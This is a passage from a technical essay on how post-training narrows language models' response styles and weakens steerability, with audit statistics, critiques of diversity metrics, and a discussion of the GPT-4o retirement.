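The same problem affects the 78% fall on PRISM. Some of the base model's answers were probably rambling or off topic, and questions about values have no answer key to separate these from useful answers in a minority style. Karouzos and colleagues say their measures detect narrowing but can't identify which perspectives disappeared. The Olmo study therefore supports claims about the range of answers, but not about any particular group of users.

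### When users ask for the missing style

A narrow default does less harm if users can override it. If a model answers in style A by default but switches to B on request, a tone setting still works. Training does more damage if it also weakens the model's ability to switch.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* with questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers that express opposite values. For example, one asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, and the answer reflects how comfortable a person is with uncertainty. The questions cover six such dimensions. For each dimension, the researchers trained two copies of a model, one towards each side, then tested both on new questions.

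They measured three things. The default is the share of questions on which the model picks the trained side when nobody specifies a perspective. Steerability is the share of questions on which it follows an instruction to take either side. Recognition is the share on which it can identify which answer fits each side. A question counts for steerability or recognition only if the model gets both sides right, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. These are the averages for Llama-3.1.

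| | Before training | After one-sided fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The default changed first, within a small part of the first pass through the data, and steerability weakened later. The same pattern appeared on work and family, two topics the researchers had left out of training. RLHF and DPO also shifted the default and weakened steerability. With DPO, steerability stayed above 80% when the pull toward the original model was strongest and fell below 25% when it was weakest.

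Most failures to follow an instruction happened because the model no longer understood what the instruction called for, not because it refused. When it couldn't recognise the answer that matched a perspective, it rarely gave that answer on request. On a smaller group of questions, it recognised the answer but still didn't choose it.

The researchers then taught the fully trained models only to recognise which answer fitted which perspective, without ever asking them to adopt one. Steerability rose to 95%, and the models mostly kept their trained default. This suggests that, with some extra training data, a developer can keep a strong default and still let users override it.

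Recognition may not be the cause, however. The researchers acknowledge that training on the recognition questions could directly improve performance on the steerability test, because the questions are similar. In a smaller test on political survey questions, the two moved in opposite directions during one-sided training, with recognition rising from 13% to 33% and steerability falling from 46% to 31%.

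The collapse was also much milder when the models wrote in their own words. The researchers asked for free-form answers that took the side opposed to training, and an AI judge rated them from 1 to 7, with 4 as balanced. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the answers still leaned toward the requested side. The fall from 88% to 0.9% was measured on forced choices between two options, the format used in training, whereas chatbot users mostly see free-form text.

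Response styles may survive training better than values do, since requests for a shorter or friendlier answer are common and easy to follow, but nobody ran this experiment on length or tone. The training was also more one-sided than a real company's, because every example in a run favoured the same side of one dimension.

Dierking and colleagues relaxed that condition in some of the RLHF runs by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. With the weakest pull toward the original model, the model's default was on the trained side for 93% of questions after training on the 75/25 data, compared with 92% after training on unanimous data. The reward model had learned the majority's view as a general rule and applied it even where the labels disagreed, so the reversed 25% had no visible effect on the default.

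With 55/45 data, the figure was 70%. The formula p^(1/β) would predict an almost complete collapse under such a weak pull, but it assumes that the reward model learned the preference exactly. These reward models were trained on only a few hundred comparisons each and barely distinguished the two sides. When data are scarce, a close split may therefore be safer than the formula predicts, though this advantage would shrink as the developer collected more data.

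### Setting a target for each perspective

Soft Preference Learning controls how varied a model's answers are but not which perspectives they represent. Dierking and colleagues propose that the developer choose the mix directly by setting a target, such as 90% of answers in A and 10% in B. Training then maximises the usual RLHF objective minus a further penalty for departing from that target.

If β is the weight on the pull to the reference model, as before, and γ is the weight on the target, the best policy gives each perspective a share proportional to

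(share under ordinary RLHF)^(β/(β+γ)) × (target share)^(γ/(β+γ)).

The relative probabilities of answers within each perspective stay exactly as RLHF would have set them. Training can still favour a clear conversational answer over a muddled one, and the penalty affects only how often conversational answers appear.

In the running example, B gets 2.4% of answers under ordinary RLHF at β = 0.1. With a target of 10%, a γ of 0.1 raises this to 5%, and a γ of 0.9 raises it to 8.7%. The target also limits how much B loses under heavier optimisation. If the developer keeps γ at 0.9 and weakens the pull to the reference model until it has no effect, B's share settles at about 8%, whereas ordinary RLHF would eliminate it. A large reward gap or a small γ can still leave a perspective with a very small share.

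The practical version, stance-distribution matching, works like this:

1. The developer chooses a dimension, such as formal to conversational, and a target distribution along it.
2. An AI judge decides which training prompts are relevant to that dimension.
3. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
4. A second judge places each answer to a relevant prompt on a seven-point scale.
5. Training rewards answers at points on the scale that are rarer than the target and penalises those that are too common, in addition to the ordinary reward.

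The researchers tried this in two preliminary runs. In each, they rewarded one side of a value dimension and set a target on another dimension. In the first run, the model's average probability of choosing the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, and the KL divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, where the two dimensions partly conflicted, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Both models moved in the intended direction but did not reach the target. The same AI judge supplied the training signal and the final scores.

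In the last step, the method compares the target with the mix of styles across all the relevant prompts, because estimating the mix for each prompt separately would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet a 10% target by using style B for every cooking question and never for a question about money. A developer who wants B available for every kind of prompt needs a separate target for each kind.

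A target share also spreads B over users at random. If 10% of answers are in B, nine out of ten B answers go to people who prefer A, and the minority who prefer B still get A most of the time. The share is mainly useful for keeping B in the candidate set so that later trials can include it. To serve the minority, the model has to produce B when a user has chosen it. Dierking and colleagues have not yet tested whether stance-distribution matching preserves that ability.

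A developer can train for a style more directly by requesting it in the prompt. Some training prompts would ask for a conversational answer, some for a structured one, and the rest would leave the style open. When a prompt asks for a conversational answer, every candidate is in style B, so the filter compares B answers only with one another and the half-standard-deviation penalty does not affect which ones survive. The model can then learn A as its default while still learning from the best B answers. This requires generating extra answers in every round, and the developer must decide beforehand that B is worth keeping.

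## Checking whether a style has been lost

After several rounds of selection and training, a model may write in style B only occasionally, only when a user asks for it, or not at all. A developer can tell these cases apart by sampling answers to ordinary prompts, then sampling again with a request for style B.

| Finding | Ordinary prompts | Prompts that ask for B | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
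| Rare by default | A few answers in B | Mostly B | A style setting, or more samples per trial |
| Absent by default, available on request | No B in 300 answers | Mostly B | A style setting, and requests for B when building candidate sets |
| Unavailable even on request | No B in 300 answers | Little or no B | Training on examples of B, or an older model |

If B is unavailable even on request, a style setting won't bring it back. Dierking and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, suggest that training can weaken a model's ability to switch as well as change its default. An audit therefore has to test both:

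1. Define style B in writing, with a few examples that people who like the style have approved.
2. Collect real prompts from the tasks those people care about, leaving out any prompt that mentions style.
3. Send each prompt to the product in a new conversation, and record which model answers.
4. Repeat with a plain request for B, then with a detailed description, then with two or three example answers.
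5. Have people label the style of each answer without knowing which kind of prompt produced it.
6. Do the same with the previous model, or with saved answers from it.

The model that answers isn't always the one the user selected. In September 2025, OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for individual messages when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, according to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). An auditor who missed the switch might attribute a change in tone to the wrong model.

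The fourth step uses several kinds of request because a model that ignores "be conversational" may still follow examples. If all of them fail, the auditor has shown only that these requests don't work, and a better request might still work.

### How many answers to sample

As before, the chance that n independent samples contain no B is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is B's share of the model's answers. Setting that chance to 5% gives

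p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If style B doesn't appear in 300 independent samples, its share is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples, so it is about 5% for 60 samples without B and about 0.1% for 3,000.

No sample can prove that style B's share of answers is zero. A product that answers a million prompts a day and uses style B for 0.5% of them still produces 5,000 answers in that style a day, though a user who wants one can't rely on getting one.

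The samples also have to be independent, which is easiest to achieve by using 300 different prompts. If an auditor instead takes 30 answers to each of ten prompts, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 answers contain about as much information as 44 independent ones. This raises the limit from 1% to roughly 7%.

The 1% limit also applies only to the whole mix of prompts. If 30 of the 300 prompts are personal questions and none of the responses to them use style B, B could still make up as much as about 10% of responses to personal questions. A developer who cares about several kinds of task needs 300 prompts of each kind to get the 1% limit for each.

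Labelling errors matter most when a style is rare. If a judge misses one B answer in five, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%. If a judge mistakes 1% of A answers for B, it will label about three answers in 300 as B even when all of them are A. A person should therefore read every answer that an AI judge labels as B.

It takes more data to show that a style has become rarer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2%, the auditor needs about 1,140 answers from each model. The developer should save answers from the old model before retiring it, because it may be impossible to collect them later.

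### What diversity scores miss

Researchers often summarise a set of answers with a single diversity score. These scores are quicker to calculate than a count of style B, but none can replace that count.

Lexical measures can miss the loss of a style, because a model can raise its score by varying its vocabulary while always taking the same approach. Karouzos and colleagues counted the distinct sequences of one to five words in a set of answers and compared the count with what random drawing would produce. On creative writing, this score rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for the Think version, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

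The second measure uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. Researchers usually average this similarity over all pairs of answers. Embeddings may barely reflect tone, so a friendly answer and a terse one that give the same advice can have nearly identical embeddings.

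Averaging also hides small groups. Suppose two answers in the same style have a similarity of 0.80, two in different styles have 0.70, and style B makes up 10% of answers. The average similarity is 0.782. If B disappears completely, the average rises to 0.80, a change that a slightly different set of prompts could easily cause.

*The Vendi Score* (2022) introduces a measure that works more like a count. The auditor makes a table of the similarities between all n answers, divides every entry by n, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ, which sum to 1. The score is

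exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

The score runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to n, when they are completely dissimilar (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026).

Suppose a set contains 90 identical A answers and 10 identical B answers, with no similarity between the two styles. The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.38. If 10 answers in a new style C replace the B answers, the score is still 1.38. If B disappears and A splits into two equally common, completely dissimilar versions, overall diversity increases and the score rises to 2, even though the people who wanted B have lost it.

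*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi Score to a family of scores that give rare kinds of answer more or less weight. The version most sensitive to rare answers counts the nonzero eigenvalues. It gives 2 for the set of A and B answers, so it detects B clearly. With real text, however, almost every answer differs slightly from the others and adds its own nonzero eigenvalue, so the score mostly reflects the number of answers.

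The user of a Vendi score also chooses how to define similarity. A developer could set it to 1 for two answers that match in both length and tone, 0.5 if they match in only one, and 0 if they match in neither. This would make the score sensitive to style, but a developer who has labelled every answer's length and tone can simply count the answers in style B.

### What the Artificial Hivemind dispute is about

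*Artificial Hivemind* also illustrates how much a diversity score depends on the baseline. Its researchers asked models 100 open-ended questions and collected 50 answers per question from each model. It reports that the average similarity within these sets exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while randomly paired answers, which usually came from different questions, had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

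In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that answers to the same question share a topic, vocabulary and format, so they will be similar even when their ideas differ. They therefore measured the similarity between answers that gave different ideas to the same question, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was about 0.7, and the share of pairs above 0.8 was 20% when a language model sorted the ideas and 32% when a clustering algorithm sorted them.

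Some of the original effect remains under this stricter comparison. When *Artificial Hivemind* used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs still exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The 79% figure can't be compared this way because it counts averages over whole sets of answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found minority answers that the average had hidden. They collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models. About 81% of the answers used a river, but 36 other comparisons also appeared, including a glacier, a candle and a calligrapher. The evidence for these rarer comparisons is weaker than it looks, because 132 of the answers listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in those lists. The models could produce those 26, but a user who asked for a single metaphor would hardly ever see them.

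When the researchers told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, a measure closely related to the Vendi score rose from 17 to 29 within the average model. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. More answers were also too hard to classify, so it is unclear how far the prompt produced new ideas rather than new wording.

Neither paper has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that usually does the same may accurately reflect human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. A developer checking whether style B has been lost has easier comparisons, such as the previous model's answers and answers written by people who like the style.

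The October 2026 version of *Artificial Hivemind* makes more cautious claims than the earlier version. A caption that described "just two primary clusters" of metaphors now describes two prominent regions in a two-dimensional picture, and the paper presents the random pairs only as a reference for the scale. The earlier version concluded that diversity needed solutions in training, but the new one calls changes made when the model answers "an important part of the solution", alongside training.

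### Asking each group which answers it prefers

A model can still write in style B but do it badly. To check for this, the developer can show people an old answer and a new one without saying which is which, then calculate how often each group prefers the new one.

Suppose the new model wins 60% of comparisons among the majority and 35% among the minority. If 90% of raters are in the majority, its overall win rate is 57.5%, which looks like an improvement for everyone. With 200 comparisons from the minority, the 95% interval for the new model's win rate in that group runs from about 28% to 42%, so the minority clearly prefers the old model.

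The minority should also compare the old answers with new ones written in style B on request. If they dislike the new default but like the requested answers as much as the old ones, a setting that lets users choose style B is enough. If they still prefer the old answers, the new model's version of B may be only an imitation.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT (see the first section) left open whether a response style had been lost. OpenAI justified the retirement by citing the improved personalities and tone settings of its newer models and the small number of people who still chose GPT-4o.

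The figure of 0.1% of users a day is a poor measure of how many people liked the style. GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, so people had to select the old model themselves. Even when they did, the system Turley described could send some of their messages to another model. A group this small is also easy to miss in a trial, since a random sample of 300 users has only a 26% chance of including any of them.

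Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 X accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the posts that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% cited its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons.

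These figures describe an active campaign, with about ten posts per account, so they don't show what the typical GPT-4o user thought. Some users objected to losing the choice itself, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to" (*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, 2026).

OpenAI's position is, in effect, that GPT-4o's style is available on request, but many campaigners disagree. A blind test could help settle this if former GPT-4o users compared its answers with those of a newer model set to a friendly tone. The test would have to happen soon, because OpenAI will remove the remaining GPT-4o text models from its developer API on January 14, 2027. It would also have to use an older version of GPT-4o. Wu notes that the API version matching the one in ChatGPT disappeared in February 2026, and OpenAI had not released a fixed copy of it.

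There were safety reasons to move people away from GPT-4o, although OpenAI didn't cite them in the retirement announcement. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had in rare cases failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company also reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer undesirable responses in mental health emergencies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a later update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced such responses by a further 65% to 80%.

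If a style encourages dependence, approval from the people who depend on it is weak evidence for keeping it. Users who tried the flattering April 2025 update also liked it. These concerns can justify retiring a popular style, and they are a stronger reason than low usage, which mainly shows that few people would notice its removal.

OpenAI's figures compare whole models, so they don't show whether warmth caused the failures. A developer can test this by asking the newer model for warm answers and repeating the emergency tests. If the failure rate stays low, the safety case against the old model doesn't extend to its warm style. If it rises, the developer can turn the warm style off in sensitive conversations and keep it for the rest, much as OpenAI's routing system switches models.

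A replacement can also disappear. OpenAI said feedback about GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o. A developer who promises a substitute for a style should repeat the audit each time the substitute changes.

### Keeping a pruning log

An audit can show that a style is missing, but to find out why, the developer needs a record of each removal, made at the time. After the successive elimination trial described earlier, the entry for style B might look like this.

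| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidate | Style B, with its prompt, model version and 50 sample answers |
| Step | User trial, day 12 |
| Rule | B's whole confidence interval was below A's |
| Ratings of B | 558 from 430 people |
| Ratings from people who prefer conversational answers | 56 from 41 people |
| Overall approval | A 0.685, B 0.57 |
| Approval in that group | A 0.55, B 0.75, with overlapping intervals |
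| Reason for removal | Lower pooled average, no known safety problem |
| Condition for a new trial | A panel that can supply 185 ratings of each style from that group |

This entry shows that the rule removed B before the trial had established what the minority wanted. The number of people matters as well as the number of ratings, because 56 ratings from three enthusiasts would be weak evidence of what the group wants. The developer can store group totals without keeping names.

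The log should also cover removals that no user saw. For a reward-model filter, it should record the model's version, the cutoff, and the number of answers in each style before and after filtering. For training, it should record the share of each style in the data and in the tuned model's answers. If style B falls from 20% to 9.5% at the filter and stays there after training, the developer knows to repair the filter.

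### Giving a pruned style another trial

The logged reason for dropping a style determines what has to change before a new trial. More ratings may be enough if style B's ratings were low by chance, but if it lost on an accurate pooled average, the developer has to choose a different objective or test B as an optional setting. A style that failed a safety test has to pass that test before any user sees it.

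The developer then has to recover the style. The saved prompt may still work on the current model. If it doesn't, the saved answers can serve as examples in a prompt or as training data, though 50 answers are probably too few to train on. With the old model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the developer can generate more answers. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a supporter's proposal that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights without its training data or methods. Some developers who use OpenAI's API may also be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

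People who like the style should check the recovered version before the trial starts. The new trial should then:

1. Start B's average from zero, because the old ratings may reflect bad luck and a different model.
2. Run the current default alongside B, with the same kinds of users and prompts.
3. Set a minimum number of ratings from each group before the rule can remove anything.
4. State in advance what result would keep B, and as what: the default, a setting, or a candidate for further trials.

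Repeated trials can also bring back a style that is no better than the default. If each trial has a 5% chance of wrongly favouring such a style, ten trials have about a 40% chance of doing so at least once. A new trial makes sense when something relevant has changed, such as the underlying model, the selection rule or the available raters.

The trial sacrifices less approval if it recruits people who have asked for conversational answers, because in the running example each B answer shown to a minority user raises expected approval by 0.20 instead of lowering it. Such a trial can justify offering B as a setting, but not making it everyone's default. It should run for several weeks, because people who stopped asking the assistant certain questions will need time to start again.
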